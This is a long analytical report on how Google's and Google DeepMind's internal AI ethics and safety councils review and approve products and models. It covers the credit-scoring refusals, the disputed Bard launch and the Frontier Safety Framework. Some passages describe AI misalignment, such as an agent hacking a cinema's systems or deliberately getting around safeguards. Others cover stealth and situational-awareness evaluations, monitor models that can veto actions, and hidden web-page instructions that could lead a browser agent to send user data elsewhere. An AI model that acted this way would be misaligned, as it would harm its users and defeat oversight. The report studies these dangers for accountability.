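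For products, Google Cloud's reviewers assessed the likely benefits and harms under each principle, discussed them in a live meeting, and wrote a plan to align the product with the principles. Members of the central team took part to keep decisions consistent.

Accounts of Lemonaid's membership conflict. Google's 2021 update listed only the four senior executives, who all had to agree, but Claims Journal described a group of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers who voted unanimously against a lending project in October 2020. Perhaps the larger group discussed each case and the four executives made the formal decision, or perhaps Google changed the committee between the vote and the update. If all four did have to agree, any one of them could block a deal or force it to a higher level, which is much more power than an adviser has.

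The Health Ethics Committee brought together specialists in bioethics, medicine, law, privacy, research and business. It covered health research and company decisions as well as products. In 2021 Google added the Health Ethics Cafe, an informal forum where any employee could raise a question at any stage of a project. The hardest questions went to the committee. The committee's work also continued after launch. Google's Covid-19 Community Mobility Reports showed how people's movements had changed during the pandemic, and the committee set a policy for when Google might withdraw them if the data became unreliable.

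Much less is known about the reviews for hardware. In 2021, Google listed hardware among the businesses with their own review bodies, but in 2022 it said it had created a dedicated process for consumer hardware that year. Google may have made an informal arrangement more formal.

Face recognition on the Nest Hub Max, a home display with a built-in camera, is an earlier example of the sort of problem such a process would handle. Google wanted the device to recognise members of a household by their faces. To address privacy concerns, it left the feature off until a user turned it on, and did the matching on the device after setup. It also tested the system several times for differences in accuracy by gender and skin tone.

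### How many reviews, and how many reviewers?

Google's published counts use different periods and perhaps different definitions, so they do not form a neat series.

| Period | Number of reviews, according to Google |
|---|---|
| June to December 2018 | More than 100 |
| First year, to mid-2019 | "Hundreds" of projects |
| Between the 2019 and 2020 reports | "Hundreds" of projects |
| 2022 | "Hundreds" by the central team |
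| 2023 | More than 500, more than double the previous year |

Based on the 2023 figure, the central team appears to have done about 250 reviews or fewer in 2022. This is hard to reconcile with Google's mention of "thousands" of reviews since 2019 in its 2022 post. The company would have needed well over 500 a year to reach even 2,000 by then. The larger number may include the Cloud and Health committees' work, or informal consultations, but Google did not define it.

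The size of the staff also depends on who is included. RESIN began with about six full-time employees. By January 2024 it had about 30, according to the unnamed sources in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. In 2022 Google said that more than 200 employees across the company worked full-time on responsible AI practices. RESIN could also call on volunteers who spent up to a fifth of their working time looking for fairness and human rights problems in products. Their number grew from 75 at the end of 2021 to 423 in 2022.

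Google carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, or about ten a week, including one of its chatbot Bard. If all 30 members of RESIN had worked only on reviews, they could have spent about three weeks of one person's time on each, but they also ran training courses and tested products for bias. To handle the growing workload, Google had its general pre-launch process check early designs against the AI Principles and existing and expected laws, so that product teams could fix some problems themselves.

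## Could Google's reviewers stop a launch?

Google's reviewers stopped several projects between 2018 and 2021, but they did not stop Bard, the chatbot that Google opened to the public in March 2023 after members of RESIN had judged it unready. Google and its managers described the earlier refusals on the record, while most of the evidence about Bard comes from employees who spoke anonymously.

### Facial recognition and synthetic voices

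Google announced its first refusal in December 2018, six months after it published the Principles. Most of the projects it had reviewed by then had passed. Reviewers had asked for changes to some, such as research on lip-reading software, which had to explain the software's limits and its benefits for disabled people. In "a small number" of cases Google had held a product back, but it named only the general-purpose facial recognition API.

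Google lost some business through this refusal. It later acknowledged that customers in several industries had asked Google Cloud for the technology. In a July 2020 post, Google called itself the first major company to keep general-purpose facial recognition off the market, so presumably at least some rivals had been willing to sell it. Google described the decision as a delay while it worked through technical and policy questions, but two years later the only face recognition product it reported offering to Cloud customers was the much narrower one for identifying celebrities.

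The proposal came from Google Cloud's own reviewers, and Google has not said whether Cloud's sales or engineering managers wanted to go ahead, so it is unclear whether the reviewers had to overcome any opposition. The case shows executives backing a cautious proposal, which is easier than stopping a product that a powerful division wants to launch.

Google's reviewers approved a text-to-speech paper on the condition that it include cautionary language, according to Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a presentation for Japan's communications ministry. Senior technical and business leaders then considered the technology as a whole, weighing better product interfaces and help for people with disabilities against the risks of impersonation, manipulated media and defamation. They recommended that Google's products use synthetic voices only with the user's consent and with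 privacy and security protections on the device. They refused an open-source release because they feared it would be used for deepfakes.

Google did refuse to release the models, but it gave up little by doing so. It would have charged nothing for them, and withholding them also kept them from competitors. Meanwhile, Google Cloud continued to offer its own text-to-speech service.

### Credit scoring

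The projects that Google Cloud turned down are a better test, because customers were waiting to pay for them. The main source is a Reuters report, Insurance Journal's *INSIGHT* (2021), based on interviews with the AI ethics heads at Google, Microsoft and IBM.

In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google Cloud for AI to help it decide whom to lend to. The project suited Cloud, which already had large banks as customers and expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. Lemonaid, the committee for custom projects, discussed the request for weeks and voted unanimously against it in October. The committee concluded that the system would have to learn from past lending and so might repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

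Lemonaid had already rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. This time it also adopted a policy of declining all deals related to creditworthiness until researchers found ways to deal with the bias. Iced Tea, the committee for general products, had reached the same view of a standard credit product in 2019 and confirmed it in mid-2020, according to Google. The policy was still in force when Google published its 2021 update. Google wrote in the update that Lemonaid had declined "many" of the custom credit projects it considered, so a few may have gone ahead before the policy.

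There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, the sales side doesn't seem to have fought the policy. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on both committees, told Reuters that she and her counterpart in sales had been eager for a general ruling. A clear rule may have been less trouble for sales than losing one deal after another following weeks of discussion. Second, discriminatory lending is illegal in many countries, so caution protected Google as well as borrowers. Still, Google gave up a customer and an early position in a market it wanted, and the committee told the sales team that Cloud could not offer such systems until the research had advanced enough.

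Reviewers also blocked emotion-recognition features, including some planned for a product already on sale. Since 2015 Google Cloud had offered a tool that sorted photographs of faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. After the ATRC held back new emotion-reading services in 2020, Iced Tea put the existing tool under review and blocked 13 emotions that Cloud had planned to add, including embarrassment and contentment. By September 2021 the committee was considering whether to replace the tool with one that would describe a frown or a smile without guessing at the feeling behind it. The original four categories were still available then.

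### How Bard launched

Until late 2022, Google was also cautious with its most advanced models. It had withheld the image generator Imagen and offered the public only limited access to LaMDA. In November 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that it would not yet be responsible to let people produce material "en masse without any controls" (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks after the interview.

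The fullest account of what happened next is Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), for which Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers and reviewed internal documents. In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red" over the new competition and became willing to take more risk. Employees told Bloomberg that the leaders thought the public would forgive a product's faults as long as Google called it an experiment.

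Jen Gennai, the head of RESIN, told her team at a meeting that month that they might have to compromise to release products faster. Google scored products on several measures of readiness, and on some of them, such as child safety, a product would still need 100%. But on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch. Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the scores, so it is hard to tell how much bias a product scoring 80% would have. The change would have given reviewers fewer occasions to object to a biased product, though they would still have had the power to do so.

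Google reportedly gave the team building its answer to ChatGPT 100 days. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president who ran the project, later described the company's demand as "quality over speed, but fast", according to Quartz. By January 2023 Google had also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessments of potential harm, according to a New York Times report repeated in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). That month Google's parent company laid off about 12,000 people, including at least three who worked on responsible AI. One of them was the team's head of governance and programmes.

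In February an employee posted "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal group. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Shortly before the launch, Google asked staff to test the chatbot. One tester called it a pathological liar. Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death.

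Unlike the ordinary employees who gave these opinions and test results, RESIN had a formal say. In March, members of the team submitted a risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. According to Bloomberg's sources, Gennai overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards and called it an experiment.

### Did Gennai overrule the evaluation or edit it?

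The New York Times had published its own account on 7 April 2023, about two weeks before Bloomberg's. It drew on 15 current and former employees and internal documents from both Google and Microsoft, but only two people described the handling of the Bard evaluation. They said two reviewers had recommended blocking the launch, and that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg attributed its version to "people familiar with the matter" without saying how many, and the two accounts may share a source. The totals of 15 and 18 make the central claim look better supported than it is.

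They also describe different acts, overruling reviewers and deleting their objection. A manager who overrules her reviewers can still leave their objection on file, but if she deletes it, her superiors may never learn that anyone wanted to stop the launch.

Gennai disputed the suggestion that she had approved Bard without proper scrutiny. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed, and that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. In her statement to Bloomberg, she said the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided that a "limited experimental launch" was appropriate, with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

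If Gennai's account is right, the executives made the decision, in line with Google's procedure for difficult cases. She did not name the group, but her description matches the ATRC. Bard appears to have had the full review that the ATRC had required for language models since 2021, but that rule did not require a favourable result.

It remains unclear whether the executives saw the reviewers' original conclusion. More important for the reviewers' power, both newspapers' sources and Gennai agree that members of RESIN assessed Bard and that their assessment did not bind the people above them. By Gennai's account, calling Bard an experiment also meant that the reviewers could list its dangers, but it was not their role to recommend against its release.

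The review did lead to some conditions. Google limited access at first, and said in its 2023 update that it had restricted Bard's use of language that might make people mistake it for a human. Some employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

The reviewers' worries were still reasonable. About two weeks after the launch, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, found that the right prompts could get Bard to produce misinformation on eight out of ten topics (Prakash, 2023, *With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails*). The test shows what a determined user could get from Bard, but it doesn't show how often Bard misled people in normal use. Whether Bard was "ready" also depends on the standard, since it could have been safer than its rivals and still fallen short of what Google had demanded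 of its own models six months before.

### Most teams did not have to ask for a review

Google's Privacy Advisory Council looked at every project, but most product teams could choose whether to seek an AI Principles review. In 2021 Google wrote that it "encouraged" employees to take part. A year later Google reported that teams from Search, YouTube, Ads and Assistant had "requested" reviews. Two employees told Bloomberg in April 2023 that ethics reviews of products were still almost entirely voluntary.

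The employees listed a few exceptions. Research papers needed a review, and Gennai's team had to examine AI research in sensitive areas such as biometrics, identity and children. Google Cloud, the only product division on the list, also reviewed its customer deals and planned products. Most of the known refusals came from Cloud, probably because its salespeople had to bring doubtful deals to Lemonaid, while a team in Search could often choose not to request a review of a doubtful feature.

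RESIN partly remedied this by searching for risky projects itself, but Google has not said how many projects RESIN found this way or whether a product team could decline a review.

Google's Responsible AI division, a separate group of researchers, had even less influence over products. It studied bias and other harms but did not run the AI Principles reviews. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, said in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* that other divisions did not need his division to review their work for ethics. His colleagues had to persuade product teams that ethics would improve the product, and teams they failed to persuade went ahead without them. Lemoine was in a dispute with Google at the time and had just been put on compulsory leave. But he also said that the company was heading in the right direction and named YouTube and Safe Search as teams that did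 seek advice, so he does not seem to have been trying to make Google look as bad as possible.

Privacy got stricter treatment, probably because the law backed privacy reviewers. A team that skipped a privacy review could expose Google to a fine, whereas the AI Principles were the company's own promises and no regulator enforced them.

The voluntary system helps explain why Google has so few refusals to report outside Cloud. It does not explain Bard, which fell under the ATRC's compulsory rule for language models. In 2023 Google extended reviews to all generative AI projects, which closed much of the gap left by the voluntary system. But Bloomberg's sources said that staff responsible for safety and ethics had been told not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. If the sources were right, reviewers lost the power to refuse products around the time Google extended reviews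 to more of them. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied the Principles, but it did not address the alleged instruction.

### Did competition weaken the veto, or was it always weak?

These cases can be read as showing that the reviewers had a real veto until ChatGPT arrived. Some of the best evidence comes from people who disliked the system, since people do not usually complain about a review process that has no effect. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's engineers could find it hard even to get access to the company's most advanced models, and often tried out ideas on other companies' models first. Product staff tended to cite Google's public commitment to ethics as a reason it was slow to release AI.

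Timnit Gebru, who co-led a research team on AI ethics at Google until a dispute over a paper on language models ended her employment in 2020, explains the same caution differently. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, and that the people who warned of harm had never had power. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she said. Gebru's team did research and did not review launches, so her experience is only indirect evidence about RESIN. But Google had commercial reasons to keep a chatbot away from the public. A search page that gives a single answer has less room for advertisements, and Google might be liable if that answer was harmful or copied. Some employees blamed the delays on fear of bad publicity, which is different from respect for reviewers' judgement.

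Neither Bard, the most famous case, nor LaMDA shows which of these explanations is right. Before ChatGPT, Google had little competition in public chatbots and little to gain from releasing one, so both explanations predict that it would wait to release LaMDA. ChatGPT then gave Google a strong competitor and put its search revenue at risk at the same time, so both predict that it would launch Bard.

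Credit scoring comes closest to separating the two pressures. Google Cloud expected a market worth billions a year and had a customer asking, but still refused. That is evidence against the view that Google only blocked things of no commercial value. The facial recognition refusal is weaker evidence, because Google has never said how much revenue it gave up. But both refusals concerned possible future income in one division, and neither threatened Search.

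The opposite case would be a minor product, with little money at stake, that reviewers blocked after December 2022, when competition was intense. A few such refusals would suggest that reviewers could still block small launches. The examples Google gave from 2023 are of conditions rather than refusals, such as the filters it required for photorealistic images of people.

On this evidence, the reviewers could probably stop a project when senior executives were willing to give it up. This power mattered because executives were willing to give up some products with paying customers, but they were not willing to give up Google's answer to ChatGPT.

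## What do DeepMind's two safety councils do?

After the 2023 merger, Google DeepMind kept its own review system, built around the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) and the AGI Safety Council (ASC). Most official accounts describe both councils as advisory. The main exception is the February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework, which let them approve safety plans for models approaching dangerous capabilities.

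### Who sits on the Responsibility and Safety Council?

In an October 2023 submission to the UK government, Google DeepMind (2023) described the RSC as a rotating set of senior leaders meant to represent the laboratory's teams and functions. The council had held regular review meetings for more than five years, so it must have begun by 2018. This makes it even more likely that the RSC is DeepMind's old Institutional Review Committee under a new name. The earlier committee met every two weeks, but Google DeepMind has not said how often the RSC meets.

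In March 2026, Google DeepMind's responsibility page named Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as the council's co-chairs. Ibrahim, formerly chief operating officer, became chief AI readiness officer earlier in 2026 and is now tasked with helping the world prepare for AI, according to Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*. It is unclear whether she still co-chairs the council, or whether King's place on it changed when the AI responsibility team moved to global affairs in September.

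The RSC focuses on the work likely to have the largest effects and reviews a new model at least twice. During development, members read an assessment of the model's new capabilities and give the developers feedback. Before release, they read the results of safety tests.

A review can also lead to new safeguards. In 2023, Google DeepMind gave the example of SynthID, a tool that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it later. The company said the RSC could act as a "catalyst" for such tools, which probably means that the council pointed out a need and researchers built a tool to meet it.

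### Impact assessments

The RSC's early review relies on an impact assessment, which seems to be what Google DeepMind called an Ethics and Safety Assessment in 2023. The Responsible Development and Innovation team prepares it with help from the model's developers. The assessment describes the model's likely benefits and risks, how each risk might come about, and what the developers plan to do about it. Staff update it as the model changes and sometimes consult outside experts.

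The technical report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), gives some idea of what the assessments covered. The assessors expected the models to help by summarising documents, captioning videos and describing images for people who cannot see them. The risks included sexual, violent or hateful output, harm to children, and stereotyped portrayals of people. They also considered whether someone could use the models to interpret images and video for surveillance, and looked at effects on the economy and the environment.

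These assessments influence what the laboratory tests. For Gemini, staff designed tests for the content risks that the assessors had identified. If the assessors overlooked a risk, the RSC might later receive good test results that did not cover it.

The RSC's review also covered only the model. Google's central AI Principles team separately assessed products such as Gemini Advanced, a version of the chatbot that used the largest Gemini model. Safeguards at this stage included notices telling users to double-check answers and not to rely on them as medical, legal or financial advice.

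### Tests that the developers cannot see

Before a release, the RSC reads the results of *assurance evaluations*, which are safety tests run by people outside the model's development team, using questions the developers never see. The developers run their own tests, called *development evaluations*, throughout training to find and fix problems.

The separation is meant to stop developers from training a model to pass the test without making it safer. For example (with invented numbers), developers might train a model until it refuses 490 of 500 requests for harassing messages. The model may have learned to recognise harassment, or only the wording of those requests. If it refuses only 400 of 500 requests that the developers have never seen, the second explanation looks more likely. The testers tell the developers only their general findings, so that the hidden questions stay useful for testing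 the next model.

For the first Gemini models, a language model wrote the text questions in 12 languages, starting from examples that people had collected and checked. Staff filtered and rewrote the questions, then divided them between the two kinds of test. One weakness is that a type of harm missing from the original examples would be missing from both kinds of test. Google DeepMind also had specialists attack the models in less structured ways, and invited outside groups to look for blind spots.

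Before the first Gemini release, members of the RSC met to learn about the assurance evaluations and how to interpret them, according to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google DeepMind and Google Research staff. This was a sensible precaution, but it also suggests how much the council depends on the people who design the tests.

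The same paper has the best example of a question for the RSC. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a stranger and asks how educated the person is. A photograph usually doesn't show this, so a model that guesses is probably relying on a stereotype. Reviews of early models that could handle images showed that the laboratory needed better ways to measure this sort of bias, and researchers adopted some existing tests and developed others. Weidinger and colleagues did not say which council asked for the work, but it was probably the RSC, because the ASC deals with extreme risks.

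By 2025 the RSC was receiving results from tests of this kind. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says the new models made fewer unsupported guesses about people in images than Gemini 1.5 had. But they were more likely to guess about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin. The models broke content rules less often than earlier versions in most formats, though questions about images still caused more violations than other inputs. On child safety, they met or exceeded the thresholds experts had set for launch.

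The report describes these results in words, without giving scores. Of these areas, it mentions a launch threshold only for child safety, so readers cannot tell how bad a result on bias or the other content rules would have to be before the RSC objected.

### The AGI Safety Council

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the ASC. Google DeepMind has not announced when it formed the council. The company's October 2023 account of its review process includes the RSC but not the ASC. In April 2024, Weidinger and colleagues mentioned both councils and cited a company web page that they dated to 2023. The ASC therefore probably began in 2023, or at least became public then.

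The council was still taking shape the following spring. Google DeepMind's *AGI Safety Manager*, a job advertisement that closed on 6 May 2024, was for the first employee to support the council's operations. The successful applicant would write analyses and reports to inform decisions and help define how the council worked.

According to the advertisement, the ASC deals with extreme risks from misuse, misalignment and "structural risks". Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues a goal its users did not intend. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, even if none is clearly at fault.

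*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates misalignment with an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the cinema's computers to take seats other people have already reserved. The system does what the user asked, but in a way the user would never have wanted. The worst cases involve deception, in which a system detects that its goals differ from its instructions and deliberately gets around safeguards.

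Google DeepMind has not published any question that the ASC considered, but deception would be an obvious subject. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of five challenges on acting without being noticed and two of 11 on situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached a dangerous level.

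The RSC could consider that result when reviewing Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ASC would ask what the laboratory should do before a later model solves most of the challenges, because such a model might behave well only during tests. It could recommend a second AI system that monitors the model and either blocks any action it isn't sure about or refers that action for further review. Dragan and colleagues describe research on such monitors.

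The councils' roles partly overlap. The ASC works with the RSC to assess AGI research and projects against the AI Principles, and both can ask for new safety research. But only the RSC appears in the company's descriptions of ordinary model releases.

### Can either council stop a release?

Google and its staff have described the RSC's role several times since 2023, including in the UK submission and the technical papers. Belias, who was Google DeepMind's head of product policy and partnerships, also described it in the slides *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*. In April 2025, Google (2025) reported on its AI governance to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

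| Date | Source | The RSC's role in a decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Google DeepMind, to the UK government | Makes "recommendations about whether to proceed" and about conditions |
| April 2024 | Weidinger and colleagues | Reviews work "on ethical and safety grounds"; can request research |
| September 2024 | Belias | Evaluates projects, "advising and partnering" with teams |
| 2 April 2025 | Dragan and colleagues | Evaluates projects, "advising and partnering" with teams |
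| 22 April 2025 | Google, to the OECD | Acts as the "governance body"; its "decisions inform releases" |
| July 2025 | *Gemini 2.5* | "Informs release decisions" |
| March 2026 | Google DeepMind's page | Evaluates projects, "advising and partnering" with teams |

The 2023 submission is the most specific. It says that the RSC could recommend against developing or releasing a model, which is more than "partnering" suggests, but someone else would still make the decision. The OECD report uses the firmer word "decisions" for what the council produces, but if those only "inform" a release, they do not determine whether it goes ahead.

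The wording probably changes because Google uses more formal language for governments and technical readers than it does on its website, not because the council gained or lost power. The two descriptions from April 2025 are less than three weeks apart, and the RSC is unlikely to have turned from an adviser into a decision-maker in between. None of the later descriptions repeats that the RSC can recommend against proceeding, but they are also much shorter.

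Google DeepMind does describe needing ethical and legal approval before starting some of its safety tests, in which people read harmful material. The laboratory's Human Behavioural Research Committee checked that participants had enough protections, including limits on their hours and the right to opt out. On paper, the rules for running these tests were therefore stricter than those for the RSC's role in releasing the model.

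In the company's general descriptions, the ASC only makes recommendations, but under the Frontier Safety Framework it also has a role in approving plans. Under version 2.0, which Google DeepMind (2025) adopted in February 2025, the laboratory must prepare a response plan when a model's test results reach an early warning level. Bodies such as the RSC and the ASC then review and approve the plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level for helping with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind responded with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. In its account of the results, it did not say who had approved this plan.

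Approving a plan does not mean approving a launch, since the laboratory can release a model while it carries out the plan. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, describes a stronger rule. Before the laboratory can deploy a model broadly, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, which is a documented argument that the model is safe enough. ConductAtlas does not name this body, but if it is one of the two councils, that council can veto some releases. The Launch Review forum approves ordinary releases.

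In 2023 Google DeepMind was also considering a system that would have assigned each frontier model a risk category before training, with safeguards to match. Developers would have had to apply to an expert committee for consent to relax those safeguards. The committee's role would have been more than advisory, because the safeguards would have stayed in place if it did nothing.

Google's senior executives also had a role. The 2023 submission describes a company-wide Responsible AI Council that assessed new and high-risk problems in developing and deploying models. It does not explain whether this council could overrule the RSC.

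### What Google DeepMind has not published

Google DeepMind has not published a full list of either council's members or said how long RSC members serve before they rotate. It has also not published minutes or voting rules, so it is unclear whether the councils vote or whether one member's objection is enough to send a project back.

There is no public count of the projects that the RSC has reviewed. Google has named some products that its other reviewers refused, such as the facial recognition API, but there is no public example of a model that the RSC recommended against releasing. Such cases may still exist. Developers may also drop a weak project before its review, or change it until the council is satisfied.

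It is also unknown what happens when a development team rejects the council's advice. The RSC would have much more influence if the team had to explain its decision to the head of the laboratory than if it could go ahead without doing so.

### Are internal councils a good idea?

An internal council can see a model long before the public does. Weidinger and colleagues discuss the Collingridge dilemma, in which people best understand a technology's effects once it is widely used, by which time it is hard to change. A council that reviews a model during training can ask for changes while they are still fairly easy. Outside testers usually start later, and the developer has to give them secure access, computing power and engineering support.

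Internal reviewers can also consult the people who built the model and see confidential results that the company would not give to outsiders. The seniority of the RSC's members helps too, because a research director, unlike an outside critic, can assign staff to build a missing test, and developers will probably take a senior colleague's advice more seriously than a junior reviewer's.

The main objection is that the members work for the organisation whose launches they judge. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind and oversees Gemini, so senior leaders on the RSC may have to tell their own boss that his most important product is not ready. When he took over, he said the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but added that "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In the message announcing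 the appointment, Pichai told staff they had to keep moving fast.

The council's independence depends on Kavukcuoglu's willingness to hear criticism, which nobody outside can check. He may well welcome it, since he was one of the five employees who wrote DeepMind's account of the careful AlphaFold release. The co-chairs listed in March had some distance from the Gemini developers, because neither was in charge of building models. But Ibrahim, as chief operating officer, also led communications, according to the World Economic Forum, so the same executive was responsible for reviewing the laboratory's work and for presenting it to the public.

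Google launched Bard even though members of RESIN had judged it unready. Google DeepMind is not known to have overridden the RSC, but the public would probably not hear about such a case unless an employee talked to a journalist.

Google DeepMind could be less secretive and still get the benefits of an internal council. It has good reasons to hide its test questions, and some to keep discussions of unreleased models private, but it could still publish how often the RSC advised against a release and how often it followed that advice.

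## Who decides whether a Gemini model is released?

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new Gemini models, according to Google's February 2026 progress report. A model that reaches certain dangerous capabilities also needs separate approval under the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). Since 2024 Google has extended this requirement to more kinds of release, but the current framework does not name the body that gives this approval.

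### From testing to release

Safety work starts well before the forum approves anything. Google's staff write policies on what its AI may produce, covering subjects such as child safety, sexual content and medical information, and testers then try to make the model break them. Many tests run automatically on a large scale. Others are *red teaming* exercises, in which specialists act as attackers and look for problems that nobody thought to test for. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 of these exercises in 2025.

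When a model does poorly on a test, developers can train it further. They can also add safeguards, such as a filter that catches harmful answers or an instruction that changes how the model responds to certain requests. A filter only works in products that use it, so reviewers who approve a model partly because of its filters need to know where the model will run.

Google widens access in stages. It told the OECD in April 2025 that employees test a system first, followed by trusted testers outside the company and then a small share of users. Google adds countries and languages gradually and requires extra testing before people under 18 can use a product. The company can therefore slow or stop a launch at several points without the public noticing.

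Experts guided by the AI Principles also review each launch beforehand to decide whether the model needs more safeguards. Google does not explain how this review relates to the Launch Review forum. The experts may report to the forum, which then makes its own decision, or they may be members of it.

Google also publishes a model card. After launch, automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse, and staff collect feedback from users, partners and social media. Google uses this information to improve the model and its safeguards.

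### Who sits on the Launch Review forum?

Google has not publicly named the forum's members or chair. It describes the forum in one clause, which does not explain how the forum votes, whether one member can block a model, or whether anyone can overrule the forum.

The forum probably receives the work of the laboratory's Responsibility and Safety Council, since Google described the council in 2025 as informing release decisions that someone else made. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since Demis Hassabis gave up its daily management in August 2026, could presumably hold a model back even if the forum favored releasing it. It would be more useful to know whether the forum could hold back a model that he wanted to release. As with the council, that would depend a lot on whether the forum's members report to him.

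### How Google reviews an application

A team that wants to build a product on an approved model goes through a different review. Google's testers check the application's safety, privacy and security against the policies that apply to it. In its OECD report, Google wrote that the results help "inform launch decisions", so a bad result does not automatically stop a launch.

By 2026 Google described these reviews, which combine its general launch system with expert checks and specialised forums, as systematic. If that is accurate, Google has closed the gap that employees complained about in April 2023, when most product teams could choose whether to ask for an ethics review. The evidence for the change is Google's own statement, and the company has not published how many applications these reviewers changed or refused.

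A review of the agent that Google added to its Chrome browser, for example, has to consider malicious web pages. The agent reads pages and acts on them, so hidden instructions in a page could tell it to send the user's data elsewhere. Google added software that checks every page for such instructions, and it limited the agent to data related to its task. It also added a second AI model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the agent proposes and can veto any that doesn't match what the user wanted. Google has described the powers of the people who reviewed the agent less clearly than the Critic's veto.

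Testing continues after an application launches. Staff repeat earlier tests to see whether the application still follows the rules. When they find a problem in one product, they can also check for it in others, which matters because many products share the same model.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

The FSF covers a small number of severe dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. For each danger, Google sets one or more Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To choose a level, its researchers identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then determine the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. A model reaches the cyberattack CCL, for example, if it helps with major attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

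Google tests for these abilities with *early warning evaluations*. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below each CCL, because a model's successor might pass the CCL before the next full round of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google must analyse the risk and prepare a response plan, even though the model may not be dangerous. The plan usually means adding safeguards.

A model that reaches the CCL itself needs a safety case, which someone at Google has to accept before the company releases the model.

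Suppose a future Gemini model can break into a well-defended company's network, and Google's experts conclude that it has reached the cyberattack CCL. The developers train it to refuse to help with such attacks, monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour, and have testers try to get around both measures. They put the results into a safety case. The approving body then considers how well the safeguards worked, how many people will get the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models.

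The body may also consider what competitors have released. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) lets the company count its own release as adding little risk if another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This is partly reasonable, because attackers would presumably use the less protected model, so holding back would protect few people. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

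If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google deems the risk acceptable and does not need a safety case. The experts who interpret the test results may therefore have more influence than the body that approves safety cases, which has nothing to approve unless the experts find that a model has reached one of the levels.

### How the approval rule changed

Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework. The table compares their rules on approval and on what happens when safeguards are not ready.

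| Version | Who approves | What needs approval | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Nobody named | No explicit approval step | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Three councils given as examples for response plans; an unnamed "corporate governance body" for safety cases | Response plans at alert thresholds; safety cases before general release | The response plan "may involve" a hold |
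| 3.0, September 2025 | An unnamed "governance function" | Safety cases before any external release and some internal uses | No separate rule on holds; no release without approval |
| 3.1, April 2026 | An unnamed "governance function" | Remaining risk, at CCLs and at a new lower level | As in 3.0 |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* had the strongest language about pausing a model. If a model reached a warning level before the right safeguards were ready, Google would pause its deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise testing, to make sure it did not release a dangerous model without protection. Google also aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with other improvements, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The framework did not assign anyone to decide whether the safeguards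 were ready.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) changed its wording on pauses to say that a response plan "may involve" one. It also replaced fixed testing intervals with an intention to test regularly. However, it added a rule that a governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

This version was also the only one of the four to name approving bodies. When a model reached an alert threshold, bodies "such as" Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council would approve the laboratory's response plan. Under that wording, Google could have complied by using just one of these bodies, or perhaps one it had not named. The clause covered response plans, so it was unclear even in this version which body would judge a safety case.

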